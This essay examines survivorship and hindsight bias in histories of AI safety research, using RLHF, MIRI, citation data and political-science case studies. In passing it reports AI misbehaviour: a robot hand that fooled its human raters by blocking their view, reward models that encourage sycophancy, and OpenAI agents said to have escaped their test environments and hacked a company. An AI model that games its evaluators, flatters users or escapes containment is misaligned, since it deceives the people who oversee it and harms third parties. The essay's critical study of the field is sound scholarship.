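# Survivorship and hindsight bias in histories of successful AI safety research

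## What a history of successful safety research claims

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing large unintended harm. The field has had its own organisations since 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For its first decade it consisted mostly of philosophy and mathematics about machines that nobody could yet build. After 2012 neural networks improved quickly, the field gained funding and researchers, and much of the work shifted to experiments on existing systems. Every leading AI company now uses one method from that later period, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as part of training its models.

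People in AI safety have started to write the field's history, and many read it for guidance on what to work on next. Two biases make that guidance less reliable. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about all attempts from only those that passed some selection, such as being remembered. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. Histories of safety research are open to both because the people writing them usually start from work that came into use, already know how it turned out, and in many cases took part in it.

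### The research behind the stories

Most of the work in these histories concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity. RLHF is the best-known method for it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into three steps. First, people look at a model's outputs, often two replies to the same request, and mark the one they prefer. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences so that it can score outputs no person has seen. Finally, they adjust the original model by trial and error so that its outputs score highly, typically with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. RLHF is attractive because recognising good behaviour is often easier than demonstrating it or writing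 a rule for it.

The people doing the judging are the weak point. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that annotators judged from flat images as it tried to grasp an object. The hand learned to block their view of the object, and they couldn't tell this from a grasp. Casper and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

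Scalable oversight, the research area that developed in response to this problem, covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. Burden and colleagues (2023) explain two proposals in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. In iterated amplification, people split a hard task into pieces small enough to judge, train a system on each piece and combine the results. They then train another system to imitate the combination, because running all the parts every time would take too many resources. In debate, two models argue opposing sides of a question, and a person who could not have found the answer alone decides between them on the strength of their arguments.

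Interpretability researchers instead look inside the network. Burden and colleagues describe a team that traced connections between artificial neurons in an image-recognition system and found parts that detect curves and others that detect dogs' heads. If this could be done for a whole system, people would have some way to check what it is doing without relying on how its outputs look.

Agent foundations is the oldest of these areas in spirit and the furthest from today's products. Its researchers, many of them at or around MIRI, look for mathematical frameworks that describe what an intelligent agent is and how it relates to the world that contains it. They believe that alignment is very hard and that nobody will align systems as poorly understood as current neural networks. Burden and colleagues thought this programme was unlikely to produce results in time if existing techniques simply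 kept scaling up.

### Who tells them

A retrospective account here means any history, memoir, timeline or scorecard of research written after the outcome was known. Some are written by the people who did the research. Paul Christiano, for example, worked on RLHF at OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, and later published his reasons for doing that work and for thinking that RLHF mattered less to ChatGPT than people suppose.

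Other insiders write about the field as a whole. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) recounts how alignment researchers at OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and Anthropic helped advance AI capabilities. Ngo worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and he criticizes his own conduct too. He gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective at all, but finds it very defensive. Burden and colleagues give a more positive account, in which speculation matures into a "rigorous, academic discipline".

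Other histories are lists, such as the *Timeline of AI safety*, which starts with a seventeenth-century golem legend, covers the founding of institutes and the award of grants, and divides the history into five periods. Scorecards of old predictions are a newer form. In Luke Muehlhauser's *How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (2026), the AI model Claude grades four documents from before 2015. Muehlhauser wrote it after a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked another company.

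All of these differ from a contemporary record, a document written before the outcome was known, such as a research agenda or a grant list. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* comes close, because it surveyed a year's papers and forum posts while most of the projects were still running and also recorded things that had not worked.

### From history to advice

Few authors of these accounts spell out how a reader should get from the past to a decision. The reasoning that people actually use tends to look like this:

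1. These works succeeded.
2. They shared trait T.
3. T helped cause their success.
4. So new work should have T.

A trait is any feature of a project, its authors or its setting that an account gives as a reason for success. It might be a motive (the authors cared about safety), a place (they worked inside a company with large models) or a style of work. For example, *How (not) to choose a research project*, a guide for people starting out, recommends a style of work that keeps close contact with reality, on the grounds that feedback on a project is most useful when it comes from information that tracks the real world. Its heuristics come from common wisdom in research and from what experienced researchers told its authors.

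That may well be good advice. But experienced researchers are the ones who stayed in research, and people who followed the same rules without success were less likely to be around to ask. So the guide gives its conclusion but not the evidence for its premises, which consists of other people's memories of what worked.

Four different errors can creep in on the way to that conclusion.

Selection produces survivorship bias, which distorts both the list of successes and the trait they seem to share. The *Timeline of AI safety* is unusually open about its inclusion rules. It tries to include the launch of every safety organisation and most of the safety grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder. For commentary since 2000, it favours items that were relatively notable or that changed the conversation. These rules would make important safety work seem to come mostly from new organisations with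 large grants, even if it didn't. Useful work by an unfunded person whom few people noticed had little chance of being included, so its absence is not evidence of how often such work succeeds.

Researchers' descriptions of their own work affect both whether it counts as aimed at safety and whether that aim is credited with the result. Ngo recalls that John Schulman, a researcher at OpenAI, gave reasons to regard WebGPT as an alignment project. WebGPT was a language model that could browse the internet, which was expected to make it more honest. It became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Most of the evidence on whether this work was aimed at safety comes from the participants' own explanations, which Ngo reports from memory. He adds that the papers applying RLHF to language models look much like what a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have written. If he is right,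 the safety motive could be sincere and still explain nothing about the result.

Imposed coherence is a problem for the causal premise because a narrator chooses where to begin and what leads to what, and those choices make some things look like causes. Burden and colleagues describe the turn towards experiments on existing systems as part of the field's growth, with more methods, more people and closer scrutiny of old assumptions. Ngo describes the same turn as the start of a decline, in which researchers came to accept almost any argument for building AI as an argument about safety. The histories are also divided into different periods. Burden and colleagues begin their modern era shortly after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was published in 2014, while the timeline has breaks at 2013 and at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Any of these could be a fair summary, but a good story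 is not in itself evidence that the turn to experiments caused the later successes.

Hindsight bias is a little different, because it could do damage even if all three premises were true. Acting on the advice requires recognising a promising project before the results are in, which looks easier afterwards than it was. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, on Sparrow, a chatbot the company trained with RLHF several years after the method's best-known paper. Hassabis expected it to fail because the approach seemed too easy. This is one man's recollection and so weak evidence, though it doesn't flatter him. It suggests that someone with good reason to see the value of RLHF, and with staff already working on it, could miss it.

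These errors are worth separating because they need different corrections. A complete list of failed projects would correct for selection but would not change authors' accounts of their own motives. Old research plans would show what people expected at the time, but a historian could still use them to tell too neat a story.

### What counts as success

The premise that "these works succeeded" is ambiguous. It can mean that the research was adopted by other people, cited by other researchers, vindicated when something its authors predicted came true, or beneficial, in that the world is safer than it would have been without it.

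RLHF is about as successful as research gets, judged by adoption. Casper and colleagues already listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with it in 2023, and according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) all of the leading labs use it. It also does well on citations. Casper and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Christiano and others with popularising the standard version and with a key part in drawing deep reinforcement learning researchers, who train neural networks by trial and error, towards methods based on feedback. But they give this credit in a long catalogue of RLHF's faults, which a citation count would still record as a point in the method's favour.

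When a researcher's claim proves right, people can easily give the researcher's methods too much credit. Ngo thinks events have borne out Christiano's argument that AI would advance more gradually than Yudkowsky expected. He complains that people then took the success of such predictions as evidence for OpenAI's research directions and overall strategy. Correctly predicting the pace of progress is an achievement, but it doesn't show that a particular project made anyone safer.

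Researchers disagree about whether RLHF has been beneficial. The case for it is that if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training makes harmless outputs more likely. But *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that training a raw language model to be helpful in this way also makes it more usable, and therefore a better product. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) adds that reward models based on subjective judgements can encourage sycophancy, where a model agrees with its user whatever the truth. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that further training can remove the safety behaviour fairly easily. Ngo and Christiano disagree about how much RLHF sped up the race to build stronger systems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* argues that some of the biggest problems in alignment are far from solved, but reports that one researcher quit his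 safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough.

Success is hard to establish partly because the benefit of research depends on what would have happened without it. In *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research*, a question-and-answer thread with Christiano, someone asked which safety research had reduced the risk of catastrophe. The reply was that direct and second-order effects are hard to separate, and that an effective algorithm would probably have been developed later anyway. A reader of *What just happened?*, the opening post in Ngo's series, asked him how alignment and capabilities would compare today if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research.

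The same ambiguity appears in agent foundations, but in reverse. One early contributor, commenting on the same post, called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AIs that companies are building now. Ngo replied to another sceptic that powerful simple theories, such as Newton's, also looked impossible before somebody found them. If success means adoption, agent foundations is forgotten work, meaning research begun in the same period with similar aims that did not succeed. Ngo, however, hopes for a benefit that nobody can measure yet.

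For each sense of success, the question is therefore which traits were more common in successful work than in forgotten work. Answering it requires a base rate, which is how common a trait was among all attempts, including those that no history mentions. A trait is discriminating only if it was clearly more common among the successes, and many attractive traits may fail this test.

Early experiments are one possible explanation for RLHF's success. From the start, researchers used human feedback to train agents on simple behaviours in toy environments. But researchers also ran experiments with AI Safety Gridworlds, Safety Gym and SafeLife, three benchmarks that Burden and colleagues describe, to measure whether simple agents avoided hazards or unwanted side effects. None of the three became a routine step in building commercial chatbots. The comparison is rough, since a benchmark and a training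 method serve different purposes. Still, a reader who knew only the story of RLHF would credit the experiments for its success and have no reason to look for other researchers who were running them.

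## Survivorship bias: judging a trait from the winners alone

A reader can learn from a history of successful projects how often those projects had some trait. But someone choosing a new project needs to know how often projects with the trait succeed, compared with projects without it.

Let S stand for success, in whatever sense the historian has in mind, and T for the trait. P(T | S) is then the probability that a successful project had the trait, and a historian can estimate it by counting. The advice to adopt the trait depends on whether

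P(S | T) > P(S | not T)

or, in words, whether success is likelier with the trait than without it. A historian who has collected no failures can't estimate either side of this by counting.

### From winners to odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, offers a way across:

P(S | T) = P(T | S) × P(S) / P(T)

Here P(S) and P(T) are the base rates of success and of the trait. For projects without the trait, the formula becomes

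P(S | not T) = P(not T | S) × P(S) / P(not T)

Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, put both expressions into the inequality and simplify it. P(S) appears on both sides, so it cancels. Since P(not T) is just 1 − P(T), and P(not T | S) is 1 − P(T | S), the rest reduces to

P(T | S) > P(T)

So a trait favours success exactly when it is more common among the successes than among all attempts. Dividing one formula by the other also gives the size of the advantage:

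P(S | T) / P(S | not T) = [P(T | S) / P(not T | S)] × [P(not T) / P(T)]

It helps that P(S) has dropped out, because nobody knows what fraction of safety research succeeds. But P(T) remains, and we can't learn it by studying only the winners.

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 projects succeeded and all 20 had the trait. The list of winners is the same however many of the failed projects also had the trait, but that number determines how well the trait predicts success. If only 40 projects had it, half of those succeeded and none of the other 960 did, so the trait is a strong predictor of success. If 950 projects had it, their success rate was 2.1%, against 2.0% for the whole group. The 50 projects without it all failed, but at a 2% success rate we would expect only about one success from 50 projects. If all 1,000 had it, there are no projects without the trait to compare them with.

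Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, pointed out to business students at Stanford that all successful executives brush their teeth (Krakovsky, 2004). Concern about safety may be a similar trait in safety research. If nearly everyone in the field has it, finding it in the people behind every famous result can't help anyone pick the next one.

The formula is also valid only if the successes in a story are representative of all successes. Authors often choose a trait first and then look for winners who display it. Lifchits and colleagues draw an invented population in which four of the five successes in a story share a trait. Only 6 of all 17 successes have that trait, and across the population it is associated with failure.

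P(T) is also hard to find, even for a trait as simple as dropping out of college. Lifchits and colleagues cite figures showing that 57% of American students have not finished after six years, but only 33% have dropped out entirely. The dropout rate is 43% at community colleges and 2% at Harvard. It is unclear which of these figures describes the people who might have founded a company. A historian of safety research has the same trouble deciding what counts as an attempt. Counts of safety papers exist, but they omit projects that researchers abandoned before writing anything up.

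In an experiment by Lifchits and colleagues, people mostly failed to allow for how examples had been selected. Participants could win a dollar by betting on whether an unnamed college graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to have founded a billion-dollar company. Beforehand, some saw five such companies with the names of founders who had graduated, while others saw the same companies with the names of co-founders who had dropped out. The analysis kept only people who had confirmed that they understood the examples were one-sided. Of those who saw graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of a group that saw no examples. Many also gave a reason, such as the persistence that a degree requires or the creativity of people who drop out.

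The participants were online workers making a forced choice with little other information, and an experienced safety researcher would know of other cases. Still, admitting in a history's introduction that it covers only successes probably helps readers less than the author hopes.

### Three traits in a set of safety papers

In 2026 an analyst built a dataset that makes the comparison possible for safety research. It contains 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, all taken from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the *Shallow review*. The analyst wanted to know whether safety research depends on access to frontier models, the most capable of their time, so the dataset records which organisations each paper came from and which models its authors used. A language model also scored how far each paper's central result depended on frontier capabilities.

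A paper counts as successful here if it is highly cited, meaning in the top quarter by citations per year (45.8 or more). The dataset also includes less cited papers, so we can see both what the highly cited papers had in common and how often papers with each trait became highly cited. The counts below follow from the published percentages. Their totals differ because some papers lack information on some traits.

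| Trait | Share of highly cited papers | Share of all papers | Highly cited, with the trait | Highly cited, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used both open and closed models | 72.0% of 93 | 64.2% of 330 | 67 of 212 (32%) | 26 of 118 (22%) |
| Came at least partly from a frontier lab | 52.0% of 98 | 36.3% of 465 | 51 of 169 (30%) | 47 of 296 (16%) |
| Needed a frontier model for its main result | 7.3% of 96 | 2.7% of 477 | 7 of 13 (54%) | 89 of 464 (19%) |

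Most of the highly cited papers tested both open models, which anybody can download, and closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Most of the other papers did too, but someone who read only the highly cited ones wouldn't know that and might well recommend testing both. Papers that tested both were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly cited as papers that didn't. For papers from frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, the ratio was 1.9. The rarest trait among the highly cited papers had the highest ratio, 2.8, but someone who read only those papers would have dismissed it because 93% of them lacked it.

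The analyst concluded that broad model access distinguished influential work. Most of the highly cited papers do have it, but these ratios are stronger evidence for the labs as the distinguishing factor.

These figures are too uncertain to base a career plan on. Chance could plausibly explain the gap between open and closed models, but is unlikely to explain the one for frontier labs. The frontier-model row rests on 13 papers, which a language model identified. When the analyst checked ten of its scores by hand, five matched exactly, and none of the ten involved the frontier-model category. The traits also overlap. Of the 12 frontier-model papers with a known affiliation, nine came from frontier labs. These labs have famous names and large audiences as well as better models, and the table can't separate the effects of each. A reader can use Bayes' rule to get from the share of winners with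 a trait to the odds of success for papers with that trait, but those odds could differ for reasons unrelated to the trait.

The analyst found citation counts for 409 of the 521 items, so the other 112 were counted as not highly cited. If those were mostly posts by people outside the labs, the outsiders' success rate is too low. If all 112 came from outside the labs, excluding them would put the outsiders' rate at 47 of 184 papers, or 26%, against the labs' 30%, and most of the gap would disappear.

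Selection also took place before the analyst started, because the editors of the reviews had already decided which work was worth listing and never saw unpublished work inside companies. A study of astronomers gives some idea of how much this can matter. In *Measuring Metrics*, Kurtz and Henneken (2015) traced all 922 people they found who received astronomy PhDs from American universities between 1972 and 1976. Five years after the PhD, 125 of them (14%) had no citations. Among the 344 who later appeared as members of the American Astronomical Society, 18 (5%) had none. A researcher who found the cohort through the society's directory would have missed 107 of the 125 people with no citations at that point.

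Citation counts are also a poor measure of adoption or benefit. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, asked management and psychology academics which papers had been most impactful. Among moderately highly cited papers, especially in management, more citations could be associated with fewer votes. They attribute this to early luck, such as having a famous author, which builds into citations that a mediocre paper would not otherwise get. A well-known lab's name could have a similar effect on a safety paper's citations.

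### When the failures disappear

Survivorship bias is worse when failures leave nothing to study than when people merely neglect to study them. Denrell's 2003 paper *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues that because only surviving organisations can be observed, a risky practice can look beneficial even if it has no relation to performance across the whole population.

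Suppose 100 cautious research teams each produce work worth 5 on some scale. Another 100 teams each stake everything on a single idea. Half of these produce work worth 10, and half produce nothing and disband. Both groups average 5. Ten years later, a historian finds 100 cautious teams with work worth 5 and 50 bold ones with work worth 10, and concludes that boldness doubles the value of research. If only 40 of the bold teams had succeeded, the bold group would have averaged 4, so boldness would have been worse than caution on average. The historian would still have found surviving bold teams with work worth 10 and cautious teams with work worth 5.

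*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* applies the argument to how organisations divide their resources. Among organisations that still exist, concentrating resources will look better than spreading them. A safety organisation deciding whether to concentrate on one research agenda or run several would face the same misleading evidence if it judged by its surviving peers.

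According to Krakovsky, the idea came to Denrell in a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said they were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought these were also the qualities a person would need to fail spectacularly. Histories of research are full of such people. Sparrow's developers, for example, built their chatbot with RLHF although Hassabis expected it to fail. Their success is weak evidence for sticking to one's convictions, because people who stuck to hopeless ideas have no working system to show and rarely appear in these histories.

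It could still be right for the field to take big risks, because one very good result might be worth many failures. Competition also favours variance. Liu and Tsay describe a model by the organisation theorist James March in which firms' results vary at random around different averages. As the number of competitors grows, the top performer is increasingly likely to be the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average. But a funder who wants to argue for risky projects needs to know how many of them failed and what those failures cost, and neither number can be learned from the successes alone.

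### When independent causes look like rivals

Selection can also distort how traits appear to relate to one another. Suppose that half of 100 projects have a strong idea and half have generous funding, with no connection between the two. Then 25 projects have both, 25 have only the idea, 25 have only the funding and 25 have neither. If a project becomes well known when it has at least one of them, the 25 with neither are overlooked, leaving 75.

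In the full set of 100 projects, half of the generously funded ones had strong ideas, and so did half of the others. Among the well-known projects, 25 of the 50 with generous funding had a strong idea, as did all 25 of those without it, since nothing else could have made them known. A historian who studied only the well-known projects would find strong ideas more common in poorly funded teams, and might suspect that money makes researchers work less hard.

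Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. It arises whenever each of two traits makes a case more likely to be included in the sample, because a case that lacks one trait usually needed the other to be included.

A recent claim about human excellence shows how hard this bias can be to rule out. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and leading chess players. The very best had tended to do less well when young, and to practise their own discipline less, than those who ended up just below them. But among young and less elite performers, early success and more practice go with better results later. Güllich and colleagues infer that the route to the very top is different and suggest several explanations.

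The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* offers a more mundane explanation. Its simulations, along with data from chess and athletics, indicate that selection alone can weaken or reverse the relationship between a trait and success. A child star can reach the elite with fairly ordinary later development, but a slow starter needs exceptional development to get there. Among those who made it, the slow starters will therefore seem to have had better preparation. This doesn't prove Güllich and colleagues wrong, since a real change in what matters could produce the same pattern.

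Their figures on athletes are also easy to misread without Bayes' rule. International juniors are much more likely than other young athletes to compete internationally as adults, since 18% of them do and the share among the others must be tiny. Early success can still seem hardly to matter, because 72% of athletes who compete internationally as adults did not do so as juniors.

The dataset of safety papers could also suffer from Berkson's paradox. Suppose the editors of the reviews listed most of what the big companies published but listed outsiders' papers only if they were striking. The outsiders' papers in the dataset would then be better than outsiders' papers in general, and the companies' real advantage in citations would be larger than the table suggests. If the editors instead listed obscure work from their own community more readily, the table would overstate the companies' advantage.

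### What a study of winners can still do

One clear success without a trait is enough to refute the claim that the trait is necessary for success, so testing such a claim doesn't always require data on failures. For instance, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it exists largely because it believes safety research on frontier systems is necessary. If this means that influential safety results can only come from research on frontier systems, the highly cited papers are enough to refute it, because 89 of the 96 didn't need a frontier model. Anthropic could reply that citations miss the most important work, some of which it may never have published. The highly cited papers don't refute the weaker claim that frontier models help, and testing that claim also requires the other 381 papers.

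It is harder to tell from successes alone whether a trait matters. If every known success had the trait, it may well be necessary, which is useful to know for anyone who planned to do without it. But every project may have the trait, just as every project has a computer, and then it can't help anyone choose between them.

Political scientists have argued about this for decades, because they often choose to study countries where the outcome they want to explain has occurred. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested the arguments of several well-known studies of this kind on more cases. One argument was that repressing organised labour helps poor countries grow. Its supporters usually cited Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast while their governments repressed labour.

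Geddes scored labour repression in a much wider set of developing countries, from 1 (free unions and regular legal strikes) to 4 (unions illegal or completely controlled by the government, or severe violence against workers). The scores accounted for 7% of the variation in growth per person from 1960 to 1982, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly more slowly. Slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. The five success stories were therefore no evidence that repression affected growth, though Geddes points out that a comparison of two variables can hide an effect.

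When Geddes looked only at East Asia, repression seemed to account for 56% of the variation in growth. Nobody had openly picked these countries for their growth rates, but East Asian economies grew by 5.2% a year on average and African ones by 1.0%, so choosing the region came close to choosing the outcome. A history of safety research inside the leading AI companies has the same flaw if success means being highly cited, because papers from those companies were almost twice as likely to be highly cited. Even if the history included every project that failed there, its sample would still be tilted towards winners.

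Another of Geddes's tests bears on the defence from necessity. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued, mainly from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, that foreign military threats set off the crises that lead to revolution. Geddes examined Latin American countries that had the social conditions Skocpol thought a revolution required. In seven cases, such a country lost a war and territory, or was invaded, and had no revolution within twenty years. Only Bolivia's revolution of 1952 fitted the theory.

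Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without any such defeat. Geddes doesn't count these cases as a refutation of Skocpol's theory, because losing a war is a stricter test than being under threat, and some lesser pressure might have satisfied the theory. So a success can refute the claim that a trait is necessary only if the trait is defined tightly enough for the success to lack it. "Close contact with reality", the style of work that guides for new researchers recommend, isn't defined that tightly, and a determined defender could find some of it in almost any project that worked.

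Geddes also warns that a history's conclusions can depend on when it stops. The economist Albert Hirschman studied inflation in Chile up to 1961 and suggested that it would come under control as competing groups learned that pushing prices up was futile. Inflation had just fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% and then 10%. It soon rose again, and the two good years turned out to be the result of one conservative government's policies. Anybody writing the history of RLHF while every leading company uses it is stopping at a similar moment, though they probably have little choice.

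Even so, Geddes thinks studies of winners are ideal for tracing in detail how something came about and suggesting what might have caused it. The better insider histories do this well. A participant can establish that WebGPT led directly to ChatGPT, which a table of traits would not show. One could then check whether other projects could have taken a similar path, and what happened to those that did.

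Collier and Mahoney explain in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996) why researchers who do case studies should worry about selection bias even if they don't care about generalising. Their warning applies to a historian who is interested only in RLHF. A historian who says that early experiments in toy environments caused RLHF to succeed is also saying that it would have done worse without them. RLHF's own history can show what people learned from those experiments, but projects that skipped such experiments, or ran them and failed anyway, provide better evidence about whether RLHF could have managed without them.

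The defence is strongest when the winners are themselves the subject. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied what influential alignment papers assume about human values. They began with four papers that each had more than 1,000 citations, gathered 576 papers that cite them, and annotated the 94 that discussed values in depth. Most of the 94 never define values and rely on people's preferences instead. Leaving out obscure papers is not a flaw in a study of what the field's most-read work takes for granted.

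Selecting papers by whether they cite four starting papers becomes a fault when Smart and colleagues draw conclusions about "the field of AI value alignment", as they sometimes do. Three of the four have human preferences or human feedback in the title. Papers that cite them were likely to treat values as preferences, and a researcher who had a different theory of values and no use for RLHF could easily have cited none of the four.

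## What is missing from the record

Historians of AI safety need forgotten work for comparison, but it is hard to find. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition of the annual review, says the field had almost no common knowledge of what people had abandoned and why, or of what they had only renamed. Work disappears for different reasons, and the reason affects which way a history will be wrong.

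### How work disappears

Published work can go unused by people who need it. In 2022 translation researchers released CometKiwi, a small model that scores the quality of translations. Three years later another team built a benchmark to test how well reward models judge translations. They didn't test any dedicated translation metric on it, and because the models they tested did poorly on hard cases, they concluded that more sophisticated methods were needed. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, then ran CometKiwi on the hard cases. For translations from English into Chinese, CometKiwi picked the version that people had rated higher in 86% of cases, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. It roughly tied with the best model on translations into German and did clearly worse on translations into English. CometKiwi could therefore already do part of what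 the benchmark's builders thought existing methods could not.

Ignored papers still exist, so a historian who looks beyond the famous ones can recover them. A historian who reads only the famous ones sees no good research that failed to catch on, and may well conclude that research catches on because it is good. Some papers attract attention after years of neglect. Information scientists call these "sleeping beauties", and Lehmann, Borggräfe and Gläser (2022) note in *The Challenges of Identifying Significant Epistemic Failure in Science* that they appear to be rare. But the term covers only papers that were eventually noticed, so their rarity doesn't show that few good papers are still being ignored.

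Other work disappears from the record because something else overtakes it. Around 2018, alignment researchers were discussing three proposals for scalable oversight: iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, in which people judge a system's work with help from AI assistants trained in the same way. According to *What just happened?*, the people behind these proposals put their engineering effort into RLHF instead. The proposals are still a research topic, but a history of what companies adopted will mention them, if at all, as steps on the way to RLHF. Such a history makes the development of RLHF look more direct than it was and leaves out a useful comparison. The same people worked on both the proposals and RLHF, with the same motives, so their motives can't explain why only RLHF was widely adopted.

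Lehmann and colleagues call a failure significant when researchers don't reach the goals of a whole project or programme and can do nothing more to fix it. Such failures often prevent publication. In several disciplines, authors, editors and reviewers also prefer positive results. Negative results that are published take longer to appear, and in some fields other researchers cite them less. Researchers also tend to adjust their goals when a project goes badly, so some of them won't remember it as a failure.

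AI safety has at least one well-documented announcement of failure. In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on the standard way of training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, taken on too hard a problem or started from a flawed theory. The people involved were strongly motivated by safety and willing to bet on an unfashionable idea. Leaving their project out of a history makes both traits look like better predictors of success than they are.

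Even a complete archive of rejected or unfunded proposals wouldn't reveal which of them would have worked, because a project that never started has no outcome. An abandoned project does have one, even if the historian can't see it. Also, if funders like a certain trait, most funded projects will have it whether or not it helps. Named examples of rejected proposals are scarce, probably because applicants have little reason to advertise a rejection.

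Finally, histories can include a successful idea but omit the people who originated it. From about 2016, researchers used reinforcement learning to train systems that translated text, captioned images or wrote summaries, with an automatic quality metric as the reward. They found that the systems learned to write clumsy text that scored well, and worked on remedies. The usual history of RLHF begins in 2017, with games and robots. Gehrmann reports that OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF, cites none of the earlier work on generating language.

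The missing citation leaves that work uncredited, but OpenAI's researchers may have arrived at the same ideas independently. This omission removes successes from the record, while the others mostly remove failures. The translation researchers were trying to improve translation. Without them, it seems that people worried about AI developed the training of language models on a reward, and the safety motive again looks more important than it may have been.

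### Work that researchers kept to themselves

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. One reason Soares gave in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* was speed, since explaining half-formed ideas takes time and he doubted that outsiders were getting much from them.

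Another reason for keeping research private was that publishing it could be dangerous. Soares compared interval arithmetic, which makes computing more reliable but no faster by tracking the upper and lower bounds on a calculation's result, with probability theory, which was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. He argued that MIRI should spread insights about alignment widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but that publishing them might speed up the development of dangerous AI if they were like probability theory. It was very hard to tell in advance which they would be. MIRI's researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders studying the same problems, and called this a real drawback.

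Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the policy would at least generate data on what happens when an organisation takes such a step (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). It has generated little that a historian can use. Outsiders know that the directions begun in 2017 were MIRI's largest focus for several years and that its leaders then lost hope in them. MIRI later added that it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, while supporting the old ones on a smaller scale. But outsiders don't know in any detail what the researchers tried, so they can't compare it with anything that worked. They can't fill the gap from MIRI's papers and posts either, because MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

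Individuals withhold work too. According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote a long document around 2018 arguing that large amounts of computing power would drive progress in AI, but he never released it. Anyone tracing the idea through public sources would find similar arguments by the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the blogger Gwern, but would miss how early it was circulating inside OpenAI.

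In a comment on the same post, Jan Kulveit recalled a retreat his research group, ACS, held in early 2023. The group discussed how language models were limited by having nowhere to write out their reasoning, and what software could help them carry out longer tasks. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. Kulveit complained that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks ACS might have grown and become better known if it had pursued those ideas. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and getting funding.

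This story is hard to check because the group deliberately avoided writing the ideas up. Kulveit was also looking back in 2026, when everyone knew that such ideas had worked, and may remember them as clearer than they were. But if he is right, the work missing from the record was better than average, and its absence makes safety researchers look less capable than they were. The absence of MIRI's failed programme makes them look more capable. Someone who knows only that work has been withheld can't tell which way to correct for it.

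Kulveit's argument also applies to the people who remain to tell the history. Another commenter replied that trouble with funding was a small sacrifice for not hastening human extinction. Kulveit answered that most people can't keep making that sacrifice, and that their beliefs usually shift until the better-rewarded work seems harmless or even helpful. If so, a historian who interviews people still in the field will meet too few who held back, and some of those will no longer see why they did.

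### Publication as a filter

A recent dispute about AI-written research ideas shows how much can depend on unpublished work. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), Ziyu Chen, Yilun Zhao and Arman Cohan compared ideas from language models with ideas in published human papers. For each human paper, they had a model pick out five to seven earlier works that had shaped it. They then gave a language model the titles and abstracts of such works and asked for one new idea. The models were much more likely than the human papers to propose bridging or synthesizing existing lines of research, which Chen and colleagues treated as a weakness in the models' taste.

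Dahl (2026) accepted the result but disputed what it meant. A published paper has come through discussions with colleagues, early experiments, funding decisions and peer review, whereas the models' ideas were unfiltered first attempts. Because bridging ideas are easy to come up with and weak ones are easy to reject, people may think of them as often as the models do but publish few of them. The study itself lends some support to this argument, because if bridging ideas are as generic as Chen and colleagues believe, reviewers ought to be rejecting them.

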